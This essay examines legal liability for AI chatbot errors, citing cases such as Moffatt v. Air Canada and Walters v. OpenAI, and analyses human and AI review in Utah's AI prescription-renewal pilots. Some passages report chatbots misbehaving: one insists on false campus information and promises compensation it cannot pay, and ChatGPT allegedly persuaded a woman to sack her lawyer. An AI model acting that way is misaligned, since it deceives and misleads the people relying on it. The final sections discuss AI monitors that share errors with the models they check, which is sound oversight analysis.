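One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, but she points out that the designers had given them misleading instruments and that managers had known for weeks about problems with clogged equipment.

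Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief said the investigation had failed rather than the technology. He had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the software.

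Elish includes users among the people who can end up in this position. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, a patient told by a notice to "check important information" is the last person who could have caught the mistake and has no instrument that shows it. She is worse off than they were because she suffers the injury as well as the blame. The comparison does not hold if the chatbot told her plainly to ask a pharmacist before combining naproxen with a water tablet and she ignored the warning, because she then had both the knowledge and the power to avoid the harm.

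Green would require an organisation to justify its safeguards before it uses the software. An agency would have to publish a written case for adopting the system, including evidence that the people assigned to supervise the system can do so. It could start using the system only after public review and approval. Green designed this process for governments. A private company has no voters to approve its plans, so a regulator would have to take their place.

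The requirement for evidence is easy to apply to chatbots. A company that relies on its users to catch mistakes could test whether they do, by giving a representative group of them a mixture of right and wrong answers and measuring how many of each they accept. Users would probably do well at checking letters that the chatbot had shortened. The Oxford trial suggests that they would not do well with medical advice, in which case the company would have to find someone else to check it.

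## Who is responsible when the user was told to check

Chatbot companies tell users to check important answers, and some make it a condition of use. Under OpenAI's terms, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy", according to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). Whether the user then bears the loss from a wrong answer depends partly on the legal question before the court. A warning can make it unreasonable to believe an answer, or help to show that the company took care. It is a weaker defence against a claim by someone who never saw it, such as a person the chatbot falsely accused.

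### A refund from Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare was about 380 Canadian dollars each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, and applied for the difference on 17 November, the day before the return flight. Air Canada refused because of its policy against retroactive applications.

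In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, and that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected both arguments. The chatbot was part of the website, and Air Canada had not explained why customers should double-check one part of its site against another, or how they would know which part to trust. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 plus interest and fees. (Two slips in his addition made the award $20 too low.)

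This check took a single click and needed no expertise. If a customer may reasonably skip it, it is hard to see why a patient should have to search the medical literature to check an answer. But the decision mentions no warning that the chatbot could be wrong. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether they would have protected it. Business Law Today notes that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court. An airline also knows its own refund policy, whereas the maker of a general chatbot cannot know the right answer to everything people ask.

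### The journalist who did not believe ChatGPT

In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. It accurately summarised the parts of the complaint he pasted in. When he gave it a link, it replied that it could not open documents, but after further attempts it produced a summary containing an invented accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

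Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025) sets out the judge's three independent grounds for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone met the stricter test for claims by public figures. He had also admitted that he suffered no damage. OpenAI's disclaimers supported the first two grounds because they gave readers reason to doubt the output and were evidence that OpenAI had taken care.

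Besides the disclaimer, Riehl had the complaint itself, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and had read in its output that its information ended before the lawsuit began. Within an hour and a half he established that the accusation was false, and he never published it. A patient who asks about naproxen may have only the disclaimer, which appears on right and wrong answers alike. The ruling therefore only weakly supports the idea that a general disclaimer makes lay users responsible for the errors they miss.

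Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observes that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this kind have no future. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI more. A company would struggle to argue that no reasonable person would believe its chatbot after spending years persuading people that it is reliable.

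AEI, an American think tank, welcomed the ruling because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check facts. It is reasonable to expect this of journalists, who are paid to check. But adding a warning takes a developer almost no effort, so rewarding warnings does little by itself to make answers more accurate. The judge also relied on OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, which are a better reason to excuse the company.

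### Search summaries in Munich and Berlin

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam". People who ran that search could get an AI Overview saying that the publisher was known for dubious practices. The overview had confused the publisher with other companies, and the first source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

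The publisher and its subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May, the regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court held in LG München I (2026) that the summary was Google's own statement, not a list of search results, so Google could not use the legal protections that search engines have for other people's content.

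Google argued that users could check the summary against its links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that people are not normally excused for a statement just because further research could disprove it. It compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, since publishers are responsible for headlines that make sense on their own, even if few readers turn to the article inside. It also pointed out that AI summaries would be much less useful if people had to open every link. The same problem arises for any company that offers to save users time but tells them to check everything.

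The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. Vetrugno (2026) notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that it is an interim injunction. The liability involved does not depend on fault. Google has to stop making the statements but does not have to pay compensation for them. The court also said the summary gave no hint that it might be unreliable, which leaves some room to argue that a prominent warning would have mattered. Google has said it will appeal. In a statement to The Decoder, it described the case as one about "specific and narrow errors" (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*).

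Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a case about perfume. AI Overviews had named cheaper "scent twins" of a company's branded perfumes and linked to the shops that sold them, and the company sued for trademark infringement. According to *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, the court found that a reasonably observant user would see the text as a search aid based on other websites, not as Google's own advertising. Each statement linked to a matching search result. The firm considers the two rulings compatible, which seems right because the Berlin summary stayed close to its sources, while the Munich summary made accusations that appeared in none of them.

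### The chatbot that promised compensation

A court in China gave warnings more weight. A man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost in December 2025.

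CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove that the company was at fault. The court found no fault because the company had used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy and had placed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It also found that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because Liang could not reasonably rely on it.

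The court said that when a question concerns someone's safety or property, the company must give a conspicuous warning at the right moment as well as a standing notice. Services for healthcare or counselling must also meet higher technical standards. Liang had suffered no actual harm, so the case does not show what the court would decide if a patient had been harmed.

### Invented cases in court filings

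People who represent themselves in court have a much stricter duty to check than Moffatt had. Anyone who signs a filing in US federal court, lawyer or not, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. Some judges now ask for more. DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* reports that Marc Treadwell, a federal judge in Georgia, has ordered self-represented plaintiffs to disclose any use of AI and attest that their submissions are accurate.

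The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of rulings on filings with AI errors, mostly invented cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them from 2025. DK Law later reported over 1,400, with self-represented litigants responsible for three in five. Law360 Canada counted 111 such decisions in Canada up to March 2026, with self-represented litigants responsible for 87. These figures exclude invented cases that nobody noticed.

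Fines are fairly rare. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found that at least 24 self-represented litigants in the US had been fined since mid-2023. One of the harshest penalties came in *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeal in which a self-represented businessman cited 24 cases, only two of which were genuine. He said that an online consultant had prepared the brief and that he had not known about the AI. The court dismissed the appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal costs.

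A British tax tribunal was more lenient in *Harber v HMRC* (2023). Felicity Harber, appealing against a penalty, cited nine decisions that did not exist. The tribunal accepted that she did not know they were false or how to check them on legal websites. She lost her appeal, but the tribunal did not punish her for the false citations.

These litigants had to check while Moffatt did not, largely because they passed the answers on. When Harber submitted her nine cases, the tribunal and the tax authority had to spend time looking for them. A self-represented litigant uses a chatbot's answers but also gives them to the court, which is entitled to expect her to have checked them.

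Penalising the litigant doesn't settle what the developer owes. A judge who receives a false brief can discipline only the people in the case, so the litigant may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a company outside the case. Bloomberg Government describes two attempts to hold developers responsible. A New York bill would ban AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue the companies that own them. In a lawsuit, an insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, after ChatGPT allegedly persuaded a woman to sack her lawyer and reopen a claim she had settled.

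People without lawyers brought about 11% of US federal civil cases for two decades, but 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. They still very rarely win, according to a study author cited in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

### When there is no doctor to warn

American law normally requires manufacturers to warn users about their products' dangers. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug meets this duty by adequately warning the doctor. The rule depends on having a doctor who knows the patient, can weigh the drug's risks against its benefits, and decides what to pass on. If the doctor forgets to mention a risk, the patient may have a claim against the doctor but not against the maker.

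New Jersey's highest court limited the rule in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999). Wyeth had advertised Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin, directly to women, including in women's magazines. The women who sued said the company had not warned them about side effects or the pain and scarring that could follow removal. The court held that a maker who markets a drug directly to patients can't use the rule to escape a duty to warn them. But it would presume that a company had met that duty if it had followed the federal drug regulator's rules on advertising and warnings. Most other states have not adopted the exception.

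The rule excuses the drug maker because a competent person stands between the drug and the patient. A company that offers health answers straight to the public has no such person to rely on, so by the same logic it must warn the user directly. *Perez* strengthens the point, because Wyeth could not rely on the doctor even though a doctor had to fit every implant.

The analogy supports a duty to warn users properly, but doesn't make the company liable for every wrong answer. It also fits poorly in some respects, because a drug maker can list side effects found in trials, whereas a chatbot's maker often doesn't know which answers are wrong. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is about as useful as a leaflet stating only that a drug can cause harm. Over-the-counter medicines are a closer comparison, because their makers must already warn buyers directly, in plain language, about particular dangers such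 as other drugs to avoid.

Legal writers have applied the learned intermediary rule to AI, but mostly to systems that doctors use. They debate whether a doctor who cannot see how the software reached its answer still counts as "learned" under the rule. They have written less about patients who ask a chatbot at home, probably because the rule offers little guidance when no doctor is involved.

### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

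The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The 1985 directive left unclear whether standalone software counted as a product. The new one expressly includes software, and its preamble names AI systems. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

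A claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The company can try to rebut the presumption in either case.

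Suppose a patient damages her kidneys after a chatbot tells her she can take naproxen without asking what other medicines she takes. Medical records could prove the damage. To prove a defect, she would have to show that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the company might reply that it had told her to check. But the preamble states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and contract terms cannot exclude liability. A court may still reduce her compensation if she was also at fault, and the company could cite its instruction to check as evidence that she was. Her failure to check should count for little if she could not have known what to look for.

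A harder question is whether a wrong answer counts as a defect. According to the new directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that bad health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader had a toxic reaction. A chatbot company will probably cite that case. The best reply is that a newspaper can still work as a newspaper while carrying bad advice, whereas a chatbot that produces dangerous answers is failing at its main function. No court has yet had the chance to decide this under the new rules.

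The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial or reputational losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt, Walters, the Munich publisher or a tenant given bad advice about her rent.

### Who could have prevented the error, and who accepted the risk

Two principles compete in these cases. One is that whoever could have prevented the error most cheaply should bear the loss. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in the 1960s and 1970s. The other principle is that an adult who uses a system after a clear warning accepts the risk that it will be wrong.

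| Case | Who could have prevented the error or its harm most cheaply? | Had the person complaining accepted a warning? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Air Canada | The decision mentions none | Air Canada paid |
| Walters | Riehl, for this one answer | No, only Riehl had | OpenAI won |
| Munich | Google | No | Google must stop |
| Hangzhou | Unclear | Yes | The company won |
| *Kruse* | The litigant, or whoever made the AI tool | No, the opponent was a third party | The litigant paid |

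*Moffatt* fits well with the principle that whoever can prevent an error with the least effort should be responsible for it. If 1,000 bereaved customers each spent three minutes comparing the chatbot with the policy page, they would use 50 hours, and some would still get it wrong, whereas an employee could correct the chatbot once. The Munich court reasoned similarly, noting that Google could compare its summaries with their source pages and had not done so even after the publisher complained.

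The principle is less decisive when the user is well placed to check. Riehl could test the accusation against a document he already had. Someone who cites a case in court can often find out in minutes whether it exists, if she knows where to look. A developer could check with even less effort by having software look up every citation before the user sees it, and Charlotin has already built an automated citation checker. The principle is therefore a reason to hold developers responsible for invented citations too, at least towards the litigants they mislead.

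Making developers pay for errors can also harm users. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that some companies might leave countries that follow the Munich court. People with no doctor or lawyer would lose the most if chatbots stopped answering their questions. This is a good argument against liability for every error, but a weaker one against liability for errors a company could have prevented at reasonable cost.

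The principle that warned adults accept the risk fits only the Hangzhou case well. It respects people's right to use an imperfect source, and it would be odd for Liang to win compensation based on a promise he had good reason to doubt. But it can't justify losses to other people. Neither Walters nor the publisher agreed to anything, and a reader's acceptance of ChatGPT's terms doesn't entitle OpenAI to accuse a third person of embezzlement. OpenAI won against Walters for other reasons, including that the only reader didn't believe the accusation.

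Even when the losses are the user's own, the risk she accepts depends on what she was told. If she ignores a specific warning about naproxen and water tablets, both principles place much of the responsibility on her, because she knew the danger and calling a pharmacist would have been the easiest way to avoid it. If she saw only the general notice, neither principle gives the company a good reason to leave her with the whole loss.

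## Who else can do the checking

Utah is testing how much doctors need to check an AI's answers when users can't judge them. In January 2026 it launched the first state-approved programme in the US that lets an AI system take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

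### From every renewal to one in ten

Doctronic is a New York start-up whose chatbot answers health questions. For patients in Utah, it can also renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The fee was $4, according to Medical Economics (2026). The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, and asks about side effects, allergies, recent illnesses and other medicines. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

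Doctronic's list of about 190 medicines includes both furosemide and naproxen. If a patient has prescriptions for both, her pharmacy records should show the combination. If she buys naproxen without a prescription, it probably won't appear in those records, so the system has to ask about it and she has to remember taking it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

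| Phase | Patients | When a doctor reviews the renewal | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before it goes to the pharmacy | All |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards | All |
| Three | Everyone else | Afterwards, in a monthly sample | 5–10% |

In phase one, a doctor can stop a wrong renewal. In phase two, a doctor still looks at every renewal, but the patient may already have taken the tablets. By phase three, at least nine in ten renewals go out without a doctor seeing them.

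Each medication group now leaves phase one separately, after doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The signed contract set a total of 250 patients, but the state has since changed the rule. Medical Economics also reported a count for each class of drug. The contract sorts its medicines into at least nine classes. If these are the groups, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can leave phase one.

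Pharmacists could also catch a mistake, because they can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The doctor who first prescribed the medicine gets no alert, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their own doctors, although the renewal appears in Surescripts.

Every renewal also carries a doctor's name, but in phase three that doctor will usually not have seen it, so a pharmacist who reads the name learns little about whether anyone checked the renewal. The state has agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber, which protects them from becoming the "moral crumple zone" that Elish describes, though patients can still sue.

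### Whether doctors agreed 91% or 97% of the time

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the cases the AI had referred didn't need a doctor.

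Some accounts put agreement at 97% rather than 91%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference. When the first doctor didn't approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 91% figure is the better measure of how often a reviewing doctor agreed with the AI, because the second review could only raise the score. No second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved.

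Neither figure covers the cases that the AI passed on. Counting those too, the first doctor agreed with the AI's decision in

0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 ≈ 85%

of all cases. Most of the remaining 15% were needless referrals or requests for more information, which are much less worrying than dangerous renewals. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements as posing between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk.

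The choice of figure matters because agreement rates determine when a company may reduce its checks. Doctronic's original contract names agreement with doctors as a benchmark but gives no number. Legion Health, which has a similar arrangement with Utah for psychiatric medicines, must exceed 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic would miss the 98% threshold on either figure.

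Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. The doctors who judged these renewals work for Doctronic and used the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about naproxen, a doctor reading its notes might miss it too. The state has since started an independent review.

### The medical board's demand

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They said the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that every renewal requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions. A patient who keeps renewing without that decision could spend months or years on the wrong treatment. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) supported the recommendation, and the American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press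 for strong safeguards.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stated that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that medical specialists had vetted the plan, and that the board's role was advisory. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later summed up the state's message when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "And no, you don't have a say in it".

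The officials' first point is a good answer to a demand for immediate suspension, since phase one adds a doctor to each decision. It doesn't address the board's main objection, which applies to the later phases. The pilot's purpose is to find out whether doctors can stop reviewing every case.

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) conceded in a memo that a patient's full health record can show failing kidneys, a new diagnosis, or a medicine that a hospital has stopped, while Surescripts mainly shows what pharmacies have dispensed. But the office also argued that many ordinary renewals rest on no better information. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Requiring a full record would also make access harder for the roughly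 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment.

That comparison with ordinary care is fair, but another part of the memo's case is weak. It depends on the claim that the medicines list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet the memo's proposal would require laboratory results before some renewals of blood thinners and of chlorthalidone, a water tablet. The proposal has no such condition for furosemide. The state has since removed two medicines from the list, including flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

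The pilot was still in phase one in the summer of 2026, according to public accounts. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The initial one-year term ended in October, and according to the state's FAQ, any continuation requires a decision by the office. An announcement of an extension or a move to phase two is hard to find.

### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI system start treatment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the service, from Nolla Health, would start at $4.99 a month. Adults with mild or moderate acne send photographs and answer questions, and the system chooses among pre-approved creams and gels. It can't prescribe tablets, and it must turn away or refer patients who have severe acne or are pregnant or breastfeeding.

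According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample. The state's FAQ describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent doctors approve each prescription and agreement must reach at least 95% before the checks can loosen. Nolla reports more than 96% agreement in earlier cases.

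Starting a treatment is normally riskier than continuing one, because no doctor has yet examined the patient or made a diagnosis. Nolla can choose only among a few skin treatments, which offsets much of that risk. It can make fewer dangerous mistakes than a system that can renew heart medicines, even if it is wrong more often. The state can also make the checks stricter again. Regulators must be told of a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription.

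### What a clean sample can prove

Even a perfect result in phase one would leave room for a fair number of errors. If the true error rate is p, and errors occur independently, the chance that 250 reviewed renewals contain no error is (1 − p)^250. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. After 250 reviews without an error, one can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of reviews.)

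| Reviews, all without error | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing no error if 1% are wrong | Chance of seeing no error if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Almost zero | 37% |

How reassuring this is depends on how much harm a wrong renewal could do. An error rate of up to 3% may be tolerable for acne creams but not for blood thinners, where even a rate of 1.2% would mean up to 120 wrong renewals in 10,000.

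Monthly sampling in phase three is more likely to catch a persistent fault the longer it runs. If 1% of renewals are wrong and doctors review 100 a month, they have a 37% chance of seeing no error in the first month but only a 5% chance of seeing none in three months.

A rare fault is harder to find. If the system makes a serious mistake for one patient in 500, always someone with the same uncommon combination of drugs, there is a 61% chance that 250 random cases include no such patient. This is a good reason for Utah's switch to counting by medication group, since 250 renewals of heart medicines are a better test of how the system handles heart medicines than 250 renewals of all kinds of medicines.

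The calculation also holds only if reviewers recognise every error. If they spot only half, 250 reviews that find no errors are compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.4%. Reviewing more answers will not reveal a kind of mistake that none of the reviewers can recognise. Reviewers who can question the patient or consult her full record will catch more errors.

Changes to the software cause a different problem. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that, in response to the needless referrals, the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may be sensible, but reviews of the cautious version are weak evidence of how often the adjusted version will be wrong. The health law scholar Michelle Mello has similarly warned that vendors can change an accepted product without facing the scrutiny it received at the start.

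### A translator for critical texts

A 2024 US federal regulation under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act already requires a person to check some machine translations before they reach a patient. It covers hospitals, insurers and other organisations that receive federal health funding. A qualified human translator must review the translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original is complex or technical. The requirement took effect in July 2024. A federal court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity in October 2025 but left the language requirements in place.

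Being fluent in the language of a translation isn't enough to check it. "Once" means eleven in Spanish, so if a Spanish medicine label keeps the English word "once", a patient could take eleven tablets a day instead of one. A patient who reads only Spanish can't tell that the word is English, but a translator who has both texts can easily see the mistake.

Translation suits this kind of check unusually well because the two texts contain nearly everything the reviewer needs. A doctor reviewing a prescription renewal, by contrast, may lack a fact about the patient that appears in neither the question nor the answer. But the translator checks only whether the translation matches the original, so a wrong dose in the original will remain.

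The rule limits the cost of checking by requiring it only for texts where mistakes matter most, and it makes the organisation pay. It doesn't help a patient who asks a chatbot a medical question in Spanish at home, because it applies only to organisations with federal funding, and the chatbot's maker usually isn't one.

### Software that a professional can question

Federal law on medical devices instead relies on the professional who uses the software. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, which frees it from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decision and let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. It also must not analyse medical images or signals from a device.

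The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients or their carers. Congress evidently expected professionals to be able to check the advice in a way that patients could not. The FDA kept the exclusion limited to software for professionals when it revised its guidance in January 2026, but became more lenient in other ways, such as towards software that offers a professional a single recommendation. Many health apps and chatbots for patients still avoid review, either because the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for low-risk products or because their makers don't present them as medical tools.

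The weakness of this arrangement is that the software only has to make a check possible, and nobody has to show that professionals carry it out. Being able to read CORA's sources also didn't always protect the dermatologists from its mistakes.

Utah's pilots don't fit the exclusion well, at least once doctors stop reviewing each prescription. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme. The question is therefore mostly theoretical for now.

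### Testing the buyer before removing the doctor

Drug companies face a similar problem when they want to sell a prescription medicine over the counter. Because no doctor will decide who should take it, the FDA may ask for evidence that buyers can decide for themselves. Companies gather this evidence through three kinds of study. A label comprehension study tests whether people understand the label. A self-selection study asks people with different medical histories whether the medicine is suitable for them, and compares their answers with the correct ones. An actual-use study tracks how buyers use the medicine at home.

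Software can be part of what a company tests. In the TACTiC trial (2024), led by the cardiologist Steven Nissen, 1,196 people answered questions about their health and medicines in a web application to find out whether they could safely take rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, without a prescription. The application's initial decision matched a clinician's for 90.7% of them, and its final decision for 98.1%. The application improves on a packet partly because it prompts users for the deciding facts, which participants in the Oxford trial often left out.

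Since 2025, an FDA rule has let companies sell a medicine without a prescription if the buyer meets an additional condition, such as passing a questionnaire. The company must show that the label alone isn't enough to ensure safe use.

Bean and colleagues want medical chatbots to go through similar tests. For example, researchers could recruit people who take furosemide, let them ask the chatbot about painkillers in their own words, and record what they decide to take. Researchers would need 299 such people, all choosing safely, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of these users would choose dangerously.

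But the text on a packet stays the same until the company changes it, and it covers one medicine. A chatbot answers questions about thousands of medicines, words each answer differently and gets frequent updates. Repeating a full study after every update would be impractical. A developer could choose a few dozen dangerous situations and retest users on them after major changes, but this would leave most questions untested.

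### A second AI as the checker

A second AI system can read every answer at almost no cost. Under Doctronic's contract, a language model reviews all of the company's conversations with patients. A second model could catch the first one's careless errors, and judging an existing answer is easier than producing one. The main doubt is whether the two models make the same mistakes.

There is good evidence that different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share errors, but so did the larger and more accurate models from different companies. Some of this overlap is harmless, because two models will sometimes pick the same wrong option by chance,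 and good models will be marked wrong together when the official answer is mistaken. Even so, 60% is far too high to treat two models as independent.

Shared mistakes also affect how models judge one another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Newer models have since overtaken those tested in both studies, so the exact figures may be out of date.

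A made-up example shows how much this matters. Of 10,000 answers, 200 are wrong, and a checker misses 10% of the errors it is able to recognise:

| Errors that both models are blind to | Errors the checker catches | Errors that reach users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 20 |
| 50 of 200 | 135 | 65 |
| 100 of 200 | 90 | 110 |

The checker is worth having in all three cases because it catches at least 90 errors for very little money. But a company that assumed independence would expect 20 errors to remain, and in the last case more than 100 would. The remaining errors are also the ones that look most convincing to an AI.

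A company can make its checker more independent by using a model from another developer, hiding the first model's reasoning from it, and telling it to look for errors. Better still, the checker can consult a source other than a model's memory. For example, a conventional drug-interaction database will flag naproxen with furosemide every time, if someone has entered both medicines. But no checker can flag a medicine nobody has mentioned unless it also looks for questions the first model should have asked.

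### Cost, coverage and independence

At $120 an hour, two minutes of a doctor's time costs $4, which is Doctronic's entire fee. If she spends two minutes on each review but checks only one renewal in 20, the average cost falls to 20 cents per renewal. This gives a company a strong commercial reason to reach phase three, so someone without that incentive should decide when it can move to that phase.

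| Who checks | Cost | Coverage | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor, before each renewal | High | Every renewal | Limited if the company employs her or she sees only the AI's notes |
| A doctor, by sampling | Low | 5–10% of renewals, after patients may have taken the medicine | The same limits |
| A qualified translator | Moderate to high | Critical texts from covered organisations | Good, because she has the original |
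| A professional who can review the software's reasons | Falls on the professional's time | Every recommendation, if she looks | Good in principle, weaker when sources persuade her |
| A test of real users before release | High, but not per answer | The situations tested, with no check on individual answers | Good if a regulator judges the results |
| A second AI | Very low | Every answer | Poor with a similar model, better with outside data |

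None of these is best on all three counts, but they can make up for one another's weaknesses. Utah already combines doctors, pharmacists, an AI monitor and, more recently, outside evaluators. Having many checkers helps less than it seems to if they all rely on the same conversation with the patient, so a pharmacist who asks one new question may add more than a third reader of the AI's notes.

An AI checker can also help doctors find more errors in the same amount of time. Suppose 100 of 10,000 monthly renewals are wrong, and doctors have time to review 500. A random 500 would contain about five of the errors. If the AI checker flagged 400 renewals that included 60 of the errors, doctors could review those 400 before the pharmacy received them and find up to 60 errors.

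They should spend the other 100 reviews on a random sample of the renewals that the AI did not flag. Those reviews would find only about five errors a year and would be the least productive in any given month, but they would show the company what its AI checker keeps missing.
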